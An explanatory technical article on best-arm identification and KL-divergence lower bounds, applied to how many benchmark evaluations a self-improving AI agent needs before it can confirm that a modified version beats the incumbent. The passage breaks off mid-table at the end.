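# How many evaluations it takes to confirm that a modified AI system is better: best-arm identification lower bounds

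## The question and the bandit model behind it

An AI system can improve itself by changing some part of itself, testing the changed copy, and adopting or discarding it. Best-arm identification is the branch of statistics and bandit theory used to prove the minimum amount of testing that any method needs to make this choice.

Suppose a coding agent that solves half of its tasks rewrites some of its own code. The rewritten copy may solve 51 percent of tasks, or it may solve 49 percent. Nobody can look up the true rates, so testers have to estimate them by running both versions on tasks and counting successes. Here the version in use is the incumbent, the rewritten copy is the candidate, and one scored run of one version on one task is an evaluation. If the candidate really is one percentage point better and each version gets 500 evaluations on freshly drawn tasks, the incumbent will still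 finish with the higher score more than a third of the time. More evaluations would help, but they take time and money. The question is how many are enough, and whether there is a minimum that applies to every testing method.

One point is a realistic gain from a single rewrite. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², an agent for machine-learning research that spent eight days rewriting its own code. It adopted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, which together raised its grade (an average of hidden-test scores) from 0.703 to 0.778, or about 0.011 per adopted rewrite.

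The noise in agent benchmarks is at least that large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each, with the same setup, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent averaged 23.9 percent, with a low of 21.4 and a high of 26.4. Scores still varied when the model's sampling randomness was set to zero, because floating-point rounding and the batching of requests still vary, and a difference in one early token soon leads the agent to try a different solution.

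*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports, from a power analysis of this experiment, that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The textbook formula for comparing two averages gives the same figures if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the significance level is 5 percent, and the chance of detection is 80 percent. That formula counts runs per version, which would bring the total for detecting a 1-point gain to 36,000 evaluations. These figures are for one particular test, and a better test might need fewer evaluations.

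### From proofs to test scores

One well-known design for a self-rewriting machine avoids the problem because it never adopts a change based on a score. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary method for acting in its environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the starting code, the environment and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. It generates pairs of rewriting code and proofs. The machine runs a rewrite only after the searcher proves the "target theorem", which is roughly that running this rewrite now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone.

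That comparison is demanding because leaving the code alone includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes has therefore beaten all the alternatives the unmodified searcher might have reached, which is why Schmidhuber can call the change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine has to pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak (Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some such cases exist) or because it would run out of time first.

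Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, say the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system. Randomness alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the axioms can describe a random environment. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that whether a seemingly useful extra tool, such as one that runs tests, helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained. A tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can formally prove in practice that such a change is beneficial.

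The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent instead of proving that it is better. On SWE-bench, an agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then has solved over 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents so far, it gets another 140. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system keeps every working variant in an archive as a possible parent, so a lucky score skews the choice of parents but doesn't directly replace a better agent with a worse one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and makes the improvement procedure itself editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes this whole line of work as replacing proof search with search over observed utility.

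AIDE² is more vulnerable to noisy scores because each round edits the code of the highest-scoring agent so far. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can make the system adopt a false improvement and derail the rest of the search. Proof may still be useful in special cases, but a system that relies on scores faces a statistical problem, and statisticians have a standard model for it.

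### Arms, draws and gaps

Bandit models are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines a bandit model as a collection of arms, each a probability distribution with its own mean. At every step, the experimenter picks an arm and receives one independent draw from it. Here an arm is a version of the system and a draw is an evaluation, so one incumbent and one candidate make two arms.

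If each evaluation ends in success or failure, an arm is a biased coin whose mean score is the success probability p. Its variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean, is p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, so the agent in the example has about the highest variance possible. The gap, written Δ, is the difference between the two means, here 0.01. The model requires a nonzero gap, since otherwise neither arm would be best.

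The bandit model also assumes that evaluations are independent. An evaluator who reuses a short list of tasks, or runs both versions on the same task, breaks this assumption, sometimes to their benefit.

Kaufmann and colleagues break any testing procedure into three parts:

- The sampling rule picks the version to evaluate next, given all the scores so far.
- The stopping rule decides when the testing ends.
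- The recommendation rule names one version as the best.

All three are simple in AIDE², which runs the candidate several times on every task in the suite, stops, and takes the highest grade. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a more elaborate procedure with stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks, in which an agent's early scores determine how much further testing it gets.

A good procedure can be defined in two ways. In the fixed-confidence setting, the tester chooses an error probability δ in advance, such as 5 percent, and the procedure must name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the true means are. Among procedures that meet this requirement, the better one uses fewer evaluations on average, and that average is its sample complexity. The tester does not know the gap between the two best arms beforehand, so the procedure must automatically sample for longer when the gap is small,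 as Jamieson and Nowak point out in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*.

In the fixed-budget setting, a laboratory sets the number of evaluations in advance, say 2,000 per candidate, and tries to minimize the chance of naming the wrong version at the end. That chance depends on the gap, so the laboratory can't tell how reliable its answer will be unless it knows something about the gap.

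### How much one evaluation can tell

Either way, one needs to measure how fast evidence accumulates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this, and an example with two coins is enough to explain it.

Suppose a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. A head is 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 times as probable under the truth as under the rival. A tail is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 times as probable. Taking logarithms turns these multipliers into amounts that add up: each head contributes about +0.0198 in favour of the truth, and each tail about −0.0202. The two nearly cancel. Weighted by how often each side comes up, the average gain per flip is 0.0002, and that number is the KL divergence of the first coin from the second. For a coin with true probability x and a rival value y, the general formula is

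d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of log 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that total by the divergence shows how long the average coin takes to get there:

| True chance of heads | Rival hypothesis | KL divergence per flip | Flips for average evidence of 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.368 | about 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0201 | about 150 |
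| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.00080 | about 3,700 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00020 | about 15,000 |

Halving the gap from two points to one divides the evidence per flip by four, the same ratio as between 9 benchmark runs and 36. Comparing two versions of an agent is harder than the problem in the table because the tester knows neither version's rate in advance, so the table's flip counts don't directly apply.

The divergence depends on which coin is the real one, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, d(0.9, 0.5) is 0.368, but d(0.5, 0.9) is 0.511. It can also be infinite. If the rival hypothesis is that a version never fails, a single failure refutes it.

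### Why a lower bound binds every procedure

Analyzing a particular test shows how many evaluations are enough for that test. A lower bound applies to every test, including those nobody has invented yet. In the fixed-confidence setting, it shows that any procedure that guarantees an error probability of at most δ must use at least a certain number of evaluations on average. The proof compares two hypothetical situations.

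In one world the candidate solves 51 percent of tasks and the incumbent 50. In the other, both solve about 50.5 percent, with the incumbent very slightly ahead. With δ at 5 percent, a procedure that meets its guarantee must name the candidate at least 95 percent of the time in the first world and at most 5 percent of the time in the second. But it can use only the scores, and a short record of scores is almost as likely to come from one world as from the other. A procedure that stops early will therefore name the candidate about equally often in both worlds, which violates the guarantee in at least one of them.

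The proof in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) shows that an ingenious sampling rule can do little to distinguish the two worlds faster. The probability of an entire testing history is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the procedure picks a given arm next, given the history so far, and the probability that the arm then returns the score it did. The procedure's choices depend only on the history, so they have the same probabilities in both worlds. When we divide the probability of the history in one world by its probability in the other, the factors for these choices cancel, however intricate the procedure is, and only the factors for the scores remain.

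Kaufmann and colleagues express this reasoning as a single inequality. For each arm, the expected number of evaluations is multiplied by the KL divergence between that arm's distributions in the two worlds. The sum of these products over the arms must be at least d(x, y), where x and y are the procedure's probabilities of giving a particular verdict in the first and second worlds. A good sampling rule favors the more informative arm, but an evaluation of any arm yields, on average, no more evidence than that arm's divergence. The inequality therefore sets a minimum number of evaluations, which for small gaps grows as the inverse square of the gap.

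Two conditions matter a lot here. One is that the promise must hold in every possible world. A rule that always adopts the candidate uses no evaluations and is right whenever the candidate is better. Mannor and Tsitsiklis exclude this kind of rule, which picks one coin without flipping any, because it fails when another coin is the best.

The other condition is that the procedure learns only from scores. The bound does not cover the judgement of an engineer who reads the code change and sees that it repairs a crash, because that information is not in the scores. Partial knowledge about the scores can also reduce the number of trials needed. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that if a tester with n coins knows the full list of success rates, but not which coin has which, the number of trials grows in proportion to n + log(1/δ), rather than n log(1/δ) without the list. The bound applies to a very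 capable AI system that reads only the scores just as it does to a simple script.

### Where the theory comes from

The mathematics began with Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which studied tests that examine observations as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error probabilities. From the 1950s statisticians studied how to choose among several populations, a problem they called ranking and selection. Robert Bechhofer and others sampled all the options equally, and in 1964 Edward Paulson introduced a rule that drops options that appear inferior during sampling. Machine-learning researchers developed new elimination algorithms around 2002, and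 two years later Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound for any sampling policy that matches them up to a constant factor. The constant in their main proof is 1/400, which makes the bound far too loose for planning an experiment. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (journal version 2016) replaced the loose constants with KL divergences. For two arms with normally distributed scores of known variance, they also gave procedures that attain the bound in the limit of small δ, and for success-or-failure scores they came close.

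### Finding the best arm is not the same as earning reward

Much of the bandit literature is instead about collecting as much reward as possible while learning. Bandit models entered statistics in 1933 through medical trials, where this goal is natural because each draw is a patient and every patient on the worse treatment counts as a loss. Strategies are judged by their regret, the shortfall in reward compared with playing the best arm from the start. A strategy with low regret quickly shifts towards the arm that looks better and seldom returns to the other.

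That habit makes it harder to identify the best arm, because the neglected arm's value remains uncertain. Jamieson and Nowak observe that with two arms, it is sensible to sample both equally often until a winner is clear, whereas upper-confidence-bound rules, a popular family designed to earn reward, sample the better arm far more than the other. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Sébastien Bubeck and others that, with a fixed budget, any sampling strategy designed to minimise regret does poorly at the final recommendation.

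For a self-improving system, the identification problem is usually the right one, because a failed benchmark task harms nobody and only the version chosen at the end is deployed. The exception is a company that tests a candidate on its customers. Each evaluation of the worse version then harms a customer, so the company has reason to care about regret as well.

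## Deciding what "better" means and how much error to allow

The number of evaluations a test needs depends on what it has to establish. Before the first run, the designer has to settle the exact claim, what the claim is about, and how often the test may err in each direction. Some choices make the test impossible to finish, while others let it finish after few evaluations but with a nearly worthless result.

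### Why ties and near-ties are a problem

Basic best-arm identification requires finding the better of two versions with error probability at most δ, however small the gap between them. But a rewrite of an agent's code can easily have no effect. The last agent that AIDE² adopted contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions with lucky scores. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent selected. A rewrite that added only this rule would have tied with the version before it, at least on those runs.

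If two versions are exactly equal, a procedure with δ at 5 percent has at least a 90 percent chance of never stopping. If the candidate were very slightly worse, naming it would be an error, so the chance that the procedure did so within n evaluations could be at most 5 percent. For a small enough difference, n evaluations look practically the same as they do in a tie, so the 5 percent limit applies to the tie too. By the same argument, the procedure has at most a 5 percent chance of naming the incumbent within n evaluations. In a tie, it therefore stops within n evaluations at most 10 percent of the time, however large n is.

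Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, call exact best-arm identification "not really well-posed" for this reason.

The bandit model rules out exact ties by requiring a nonzero gap, but the number of evaluations needed still grows as the inverse square of the gap, so no finite number is enough for every nonzero gap.

Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki (2024), in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting*, prove that if the true means are drawn from a bell curve, any procedure that is reliable for every possible gap needs infinitely many evaluations on average. With two arms, the chance of a gap smaller than Δ is roughly proportional to Δ, and each such case needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to 1/Δ². These cases therefore add an amount at least proportional to 1/Δ to the average, which grows without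 limit as Δ shrinks.

Close options are hard to tell apart even when the gap is much larger than one point. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tests a statistical certificate for the best action an agent can take after a failure, using simulated actions with known success rates. The test certified the best action 97.9 percent of the time with a 40-point gap and 128 runs per action, but less than 0.1 percent of the time with a 6-point gap, even with 512 runs per action. The certificate uses a conservative general-purpose inequality, and a sharper test would need fewer runs.

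### Adding a tolerance

The usual fix is to ignore small differences. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2023), in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond*, call an arm ε-good if its mean is within ε of the best mean. The procedure then has to return an ε-good arm with probability at least 1 − δ. When only two versions are compared and their means are within ε of each other, either answer is correct.

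To see why this makes the cost finite, go back to the two worlds used to prove the lower bound. Suppose the candidate is ahead by Δ. Without a tolerance, naming it becomes an error as soon as it falls just behind, so the two worlds differ by little more than Δ. With a tolerance, naming it is an error only if it falls behind by more than ε, so the worlds differ by Δ + ε and are easier to tell apart. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², Garivier and Kaufmann show that the minimum average total, when δ is small, is about

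8σ² log(1/δ) / (|Δ| + ε)².

At an exact tie this is 8σ² log(1/δ)/ε², the same number of evaluations needed to find an exact winner when the gap is ε. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of evaluations needed at a tie.

Jang and colleagues offer an alternative for testers who know how gaps are distributed. Their procedure has to be right with probability 1 − δ on average over that distribution, so it can stop before resolving the few hardest cases. The average number of evaluations is then finite, but it grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), which is much worse for a tester who wants very few errors. The designer of a self-improving system also may not know the distribution of gaps.

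### Where to put the bar for adoption

Another way an acceptance rule can avoid endless testing is to require proof only for replacing the incumbent. The system can test up to a fixed limit and keep the incumbent if the evidence is still too weak. Testing then stops at the limit even if the two versions are equally good, but the system will miss some real improvements.

The designer still has to decide what the evidence must show:

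| Claim to confirm | Adopting the candidate is an error if | A candidate identical to the incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict improvement | it is equal or worse | should fail |
| Improvement by a useful margin | its gain is below the margin | should fail |
| Not worse by more than ε | it is worse by ε or more | may pass |

Wu and colleagues define "better" as strict improvement, so adopting a change with no effect counts as an error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. It requires at least one primary measure to improve by a useful margin, and no protected measure may fall by more than its own tolerance. The system checks both conditions against the lower end of a confidence interval, so a large observed gain from a small sample may fail, and a tiny gain may fail even if it is measured very precisely.

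The "not worse by more than ε" claim comes from drug trials, where statisticians call it non-inferiority. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use it to decide which changes an agent may make to its own prompts, memory and workflow. Every real improvement, however small, exceeds the threshold for acceptance by at least ε, so one sample size can be enough to accept nearly all of them. The proof that their test does so with enough data requires a positive ε. But they set ε at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scores 0.09 lower than the current version counts as acceptable. When they raised ε in one set of experiments, the system accepted more of the real improvements but also more changes that were not improvements.

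Small permitted losses can also add up. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study this "bio-creep" in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They judge each update on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one measure and loses no more than five points on the other.

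In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version therefore let the software deteriorate steadily. If proposals are compared only with the original version, the software can improve a lot and then lose all of that gain. Feng and colleagues prevented the decline by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. Any self-improving system that uses a tolerance needs a similar safeguard, since it may make far more updates than a medical device does.

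### What the system is adopting

Suppose an automated training loop lowers its learning rate, trains a new model from the current one, and measures higher accuracy. It could adopt the new model or adopt the lower learning rate for all future training. Wu and colleagues point out that these decisions need different evidence. The first two rows of the table below follow their account, and the third extends it to agents that improve other agents.

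| What the system adopts | One paired sample | What a successful test supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A frozen model | Both models' scores on one newly drawn example | A higher average score on examples of that kind |
| A training procedure | The scores from one fresh training run of each procedure | A higher average score over the procedure's random runs |
| An agent that improves other agents | The final grades from one whole self-improvement run led by each agent | A higher average final grade after runs of that length |

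A worse training procedure sometimes produces the better model by luck, so certifying one model is weak evidence about the procedure behind it. Comparing procedures also takes far more computation, because each sample requires two training runs instead of one prediction from each of two frozen models. In a short demonstration on an image-recognition dataset, Wu and colleagues certified one new model and rejected the next. Their older comparisons of training procedures, which used several random seeds, never produced enough evidence to certify a procedure.

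A coding agent falls between the first two rows. Its code is frozen, but its behavior varies from run to run, so a sample includes both a task and the randomness of one attempt. If the tasks are always the same, more runs make the score on those tasks more precise but provide no information about other tasks. In AIDE², for example, the agent from step 85 scored higher than the agent from step 47 on the fixed selection suite, but each had the higher average on two of the four outside benchmarks.

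### Task scores and the ability to improve

The third row of the table matters because a self-improving system needs versions that are good at producing better versions. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* says that an agent's own success rate on tasks poorly predicts what its descendants achieve. Following the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine, its system chooses parents by their descendants' results.

Srikanth and colleagues tried to directly measure the ability to improve, in what they call the ignition test. They asked whether an agent discovered by AIDE² ran the improvement loop better than the human-designed agent that had discovered it. Each agent led three independent runs of 50 steps. All six runs began by editing the discovered agent itself, which was the incumbent from step 47 of the original run.

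The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-designed agent's after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive on both final performance and speed. They saw no obvious sign that the discovered agent was worse at the job.

The six runs contained 300 steps, and at each step the system proposed a new agent and graded it on a whole suite of research tasks. This produced only three samples per arm. Even if all three runs of the discovered agent had finished ahead of all three runs of the other agent, the evidence would have been weak, because there is a 1 in 20 chance of that happening when the two agents are equally good. Runs also vary a lot. The original 100-agent run adopted seven rewrites, while two more runs of the same protocol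 adopted two and four.

The original run took eight days, so at the same pace the six shorter runs would take about 24 days of machine time if run one after another. Srikanth and colleagues say a firmer answer would be prohibitively expensive. A system can therefore confirm cheaply that a successor scores higher on tasks without establishing whether the successor is better at making improvements.

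### Two error rates and a base rate

An acceptance rule has two error rates to set, whereas best-arm identification usually uses a single δ for both. The first is the false acceptance rate, which is the chance of adopting a candidate that isn't better. The second is the chance of rejecting one that is better, usually by at least the smallest gain the designer cares about. Power is one minus this second rate. Without a power requirement, a system could avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything.

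Even with a false acceptance rate of 5 percent, fewer than half of adopted changes can be improvements. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are better than the incumbent. With 80 percent power, it adopts on average 40 of those 50, along with 47.5 of the other 950. Only about 46 percent of the adopted changes (40 of 87.5) are then better.

The same calculation with other values shows what matters most:

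| Candidates that are better | False acceptance | Power | Adopted candidates that are better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 80% | 81% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 50% | 62% | 6% |

The last row describes a system that evaluates each version 500 times and adopts whichever scores higher, when real improvements add one point and the other candidates have no effect. This rule does little to separate real improvements from changes that have no effect. Lowering the false acceptance rate from 5 to 1 percent, however, is worth the extra evaluations. With power held at 80 percent, it takes only about 60 percent more evaluations, by the textbook formula for comparing two averages, and raises the share of adopted changes that are better from 46 to 81 percent.

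These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that every candidate that isn't better has the full 5 percent chance of passing. That is about right for changes with no effect, but a clearly harmful change will pass much less often. If half of the 950 were so bad that they never passed, about 63 percent of adopted changes would be improvements.

The share of proposals that a system adopts doesn't show how many were real improvements. A system with a 5 percent false acceptance rate would adopt about 5 percent of its proposals even if none of them had any effect. AIDE² adopted 7 percent, though it used a different rule. Its last agent beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks, which is better evidence that some of its changes were real improvements.

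Designers can also control the share of adopted changes that are bad, instead of the error rate of each test. Gao and colleagues define a "false evolution rate", the expected share of adopted updates that lose ε or more, and limit it to 30 percent in their main experiments. They also found that when a rule adopted any candidate with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59 percent of the adopted updates were not improvements. A stricter goal is to limit the chance of even one false acceptance during the system's lifetime, which requires spreading a fixed error budget over many rounds.

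### When the evaluator changes too

So far the scoring method has stayed fixed. But as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explained in July 2026, a fixed test eventually stops distinguishing strong candidates from each other, and improvement stalls. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore improves the evaluator along with the agents. For tasks such as writing scientific papers, the evaluator is an AI agent that reviews the papers.

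A score then depends on which reviewer gave it. In the paper's experiments, one AI reviewer accepted 64 percent of the papers from a baseline writer and 81 percent of those from a writer produced by the new system. A stricter reviewer accepted 10 percent and 29 percent, so both reviewers preferred the new writer. But if the system had compared the baseline's 64 percent from the first reviewer with the new writer's 29 percent from the stricter one, it would have rejected the better writer. More evaluations wouldn't fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between two different reviewers' scores.

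The Red Queen Gödel Machine handles this by dividing its search into epochs. It freezes the evaluator during each epoch, so all agents face the same standard. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents as needed. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

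Rescoring everything after every evaluation would make the total work grow with the square of the budget. The system instead allows replacements only at checkpoints spaced further and further apart. If the evaluation count doubles from one checkpoint to the next, rescoring adds at most twice the original budget.

Choosing a new evaluator is also a best-arm problem, with the fixed examples as the common standard, and it can go wrong in the same way. If each evaluator's estimated accuracy may be off by two points, the winner may be up to four points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The fixed examples also limit what the system can learn to judge, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, because they reward only the qualities they already measure.

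There is no fixed set of correct answers for the paper writers, so the system can identify only the best writer of each epoch. To compare writers from different epochs, the researchers had to rescore them with one panel of reviewers. Likewise, a test that confirms a successor is better under one evaluator doesn't confirm that it is better under the next. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator, and they keep the evaluator outside the part of the system that candidates may rewrite.

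## Calculating the fewest evaluations that can tell two versions apart

Once the designer has chosen the claim and the error rates, the minimum number of evaluations depends on how much the two versions' scores vary and how far apart their means are. If the candidate solves 51 percent of tasks, the incumbent solves 50 percent, and the error probability is 5 percent, the average number of evaluations must be at least about 42,400. The calculation uses only the KL divergence and the argument that a reliable procedure must give different answers in two similar cases.

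### How much evidence a verdict needs

Call the case above the actual world, and imagine a second world in which the incumbent is better. In the actual world, each evaluation of the candidate adds evidence against the second world. The average amount is the KL divergence between the candidate's score distributions in the two worlds, written KL₁. An evaluation of the incumbent adds KL₂. If the procedure evaluates the candidate N₁ times and the incumbent N₂ times, the average total is

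E[N₁] × KL₁ + E[N₂] × KL₂,

where E[ ] means the average over many repetitions of the whole test.

This formula isn't obvious, because N₁ and N₂ depend on the scores, and a tester might hope to gain by stopping after a run of lucky scores. Kaufmann and colleagues rule this out with Wald's lemma. If the decision to continue depends only on scores already seen, the average total is still the average number of scores times the average contribution of each score.

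The next step is to find how large that total must be. Take all the testing records that end with the procedure naming the candidate. With δ at 5 percent, their combined probability is at least 0.95 in the actual world and at most 0.05 in the second, so they are at least 19 times as probable in the actual world. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, the average evidence in these records is at least log 19, or 2.94. Records that end with the wrong verdict can point the other way. For a procedure that errs exactly 5 percent of the time in each world, they point the wrong way by at most 2.94 on average. Over all records, the average evidence is then at least

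0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65.

A procedure that errs less often needs more. The figure of 2.65 is also the KL divergence d(0.95, 0.05). For a verdict that has probability x in the actual world and y in the second, the general inequality, Lemma 1 of Kaufmann and colleagues, is

E[N₁] × KL₁ + E[N₂] × KL₂ ≥ d(x, y).

The lemma requires that any score possible in one world is also possible in the other.

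*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a shorter proof of the same inequality. The left side equals the KL divergence between the two worlds' distributions of complete testing records. A verdict summarizes the record and can't contain more evidence than the record does, so the divergence between the two distributions of verdicts can't be larger.

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) uses this chain of steps to measure what makes real procedures need more evaluations than the minimum. A procedure may need extra evaluations because its verdict discards some of the recorded evidence, because it errs less often than its guarantee allows, or because it divides its evaluations badly between the versions.

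For a procedure with error probability δ, the right side of the inequality is at least d(1 − δ, δ). Kaufmann and colleagues replace this with log(1/(2.4δ)), which is simpler and never larger. At δ = 5 percent, the simpler expression is 2.12 and d(1 − δ, δ) is 2.65, so the published formula gives a minimum 20 percent lower than d(1 − δ, δ) would. The figures below use the simpler expression unless they involve two different error rates.

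### Why the second world moves both versions

Lemma 1 applies to every second world in which the incumbent is better. Each of these worlds sets a requirement, and the procedure has to meet them all. For success rates of 51 and 50 percent, three of them show where the minimum comes from:

| Second world | Evidence per candidate evaluation | Evidence per incumbent evaluation | Evaluations required |
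| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate falls to just under 50% | 0.0002 | 0 | 10,600 of the candidate |
| Incumbent rises to just over 51% | 0 | 0.0002 | 10,600 of the incumbent |
| Both move to about 50.5%, with the incumbent barely ahead | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 42,400 in total |

Moving one version at a time shows that the test needs at least 21,200 evaluations. Moving both doubles that minimum, because the evidence in a score grows with the square of the distance moved. The candidate has to fall a full point if it moves alone, but if both versions move, each moves only half a point, so an evaluation of either one provides a quarter as much evidence. Evaluating one version more often than the other doesn't reduce the total, since an evaluation of either provides the same amount of evidence.

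Theorem 6 of Kaufmann and colleagues turns this into a general bound for two versions:

E[N₁ + N₂] ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)) / c\*.

To find c\*, take the larger of KL₁ and KL₂ in each second world where the incumbent is better, and then find the world where this value is smallest. The larger divergence is the right one to use because a tester could spend every evaluation on the more informative version. If the tester has to evaluate both versions equally often, the average of the two divergences replaces the larger one, and the minimum is the same or higher. (With many candidates, moving one version at a time is still useful, because the separate requirements add up.)

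The minimum is an average over repetitions of the test, so a particular test may finish sooner.

### Formulas for averages and for pass/fail scores

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, with known standard deviations σ₁ for the candidate and σ₂ for the incumbent. The second world that is hardest to rule out moves both means to a common point, and each mean moves by the same number of its own standard deviations, Δ/(σ₁ + σ₂). The KL divergence is half the square of that number for either version, so the minimum total is

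2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ² × log(1/(2.4δ)).

To approach this minimum, the tester should divide the evaluations in proportion to the standard deviations. For example, if the candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the incumbent's have one of 0.1, and the gap is 0.01, the minimum at δ = 5 percent is about 6,800 evaluations, with three quarters of them spent on the candidate. A tester who divides them equally needs at least 8,500. Equal division at most doubles the minimum, and it requires no extra evaluations when the standard deviations are equal.

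A pass/fail score has variance μ(1 − μ), where μ is the success rate. Two versions with a small gap have nearly the same variance, so the minimum is approximately

8μ(1 − μ)/Δ² × log(1/(2.4δ)).

Kaufmann and colleagues show that little can be gained here by evaluating one version more often than the other. Near a success rate of 50 percent, 8μ(1 − μ) is 2, and with δ at 5 percent the formula gives:

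| Gap, in percentage points | Minimum evaluations, both versions together | Per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 424 | 212 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 850 |
| 2 | 10,600 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 42,400 | 21,200 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |

These totals assume that every evaluation uses a freshly drawn task; running both versions on the same tasks can reduce them.

Agent leaderboards often use far fewer evaluations than this. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared 34 agent runs on the same 48 SWE-bench tasks. One run scored 14.6 points below the leader, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the formula, detecting a gap of that size between success rates near 50 percent takes about 200 independent evaluations, and two runs on 48 tasks supply only 96. The comparison is rough because their test uses shared tasks and corrects for the many pairs compared.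 They also took the best agents at each price on seven benchmarks and ordered them by cost. Of the 35 steps up to a more expensive agent, 27 brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

The number of evaluations depends far more on the gap than on the error probability δ. If the gap is ten times smaller, the test needs 100 times as many evaluations. Making δ 100 times smaller, from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, raises the logarithm only from 2.12 to 6.73, so the test needs about 3.2 times as many. A laboratory that can run enough evaluations to detect a one-point gain can therefore become nearly certain of it by running about three times as many, but that would still be far too few to detect a gain of a tenth of a point.

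Testing several changes together can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. If five one-point gains add up, one test of the combined change needs about 1,700 evaluations, while testing the changes separately needs 42,400 for each one. The combined test doesn't show which changes helped, and one harmful change could cancel out some of the gain.

### When the two errors have different limits

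Let α be the limit on false acceptances and β the limit on missed improvements. Suppose the designer wants to detect gains of at least Δ. When the candidate really is better by Δ, the rule must accept it with probability at least 1 − β. In a second world where the versions are tied, it must accept with probability at most α. Lemma 1 then requires average evidence of at least

d(1 − β, α) = (1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α)).

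For pass/fail scores, this quantity takes the place of log(1/(2.4δ)) in the formula.

Rejecting a candidate also takes evidence. If the candidate has no effect, the second world is one in which it is better by Δ, and the requirement becomes d(1 − α, β). For success rates near 50 percent and a Δ of one point, the minimum averages are:

| False acceptance limit α | Power 1 − β | Candidate is one point better | Candidate has no effect |
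| --- | --- | --- | --- |
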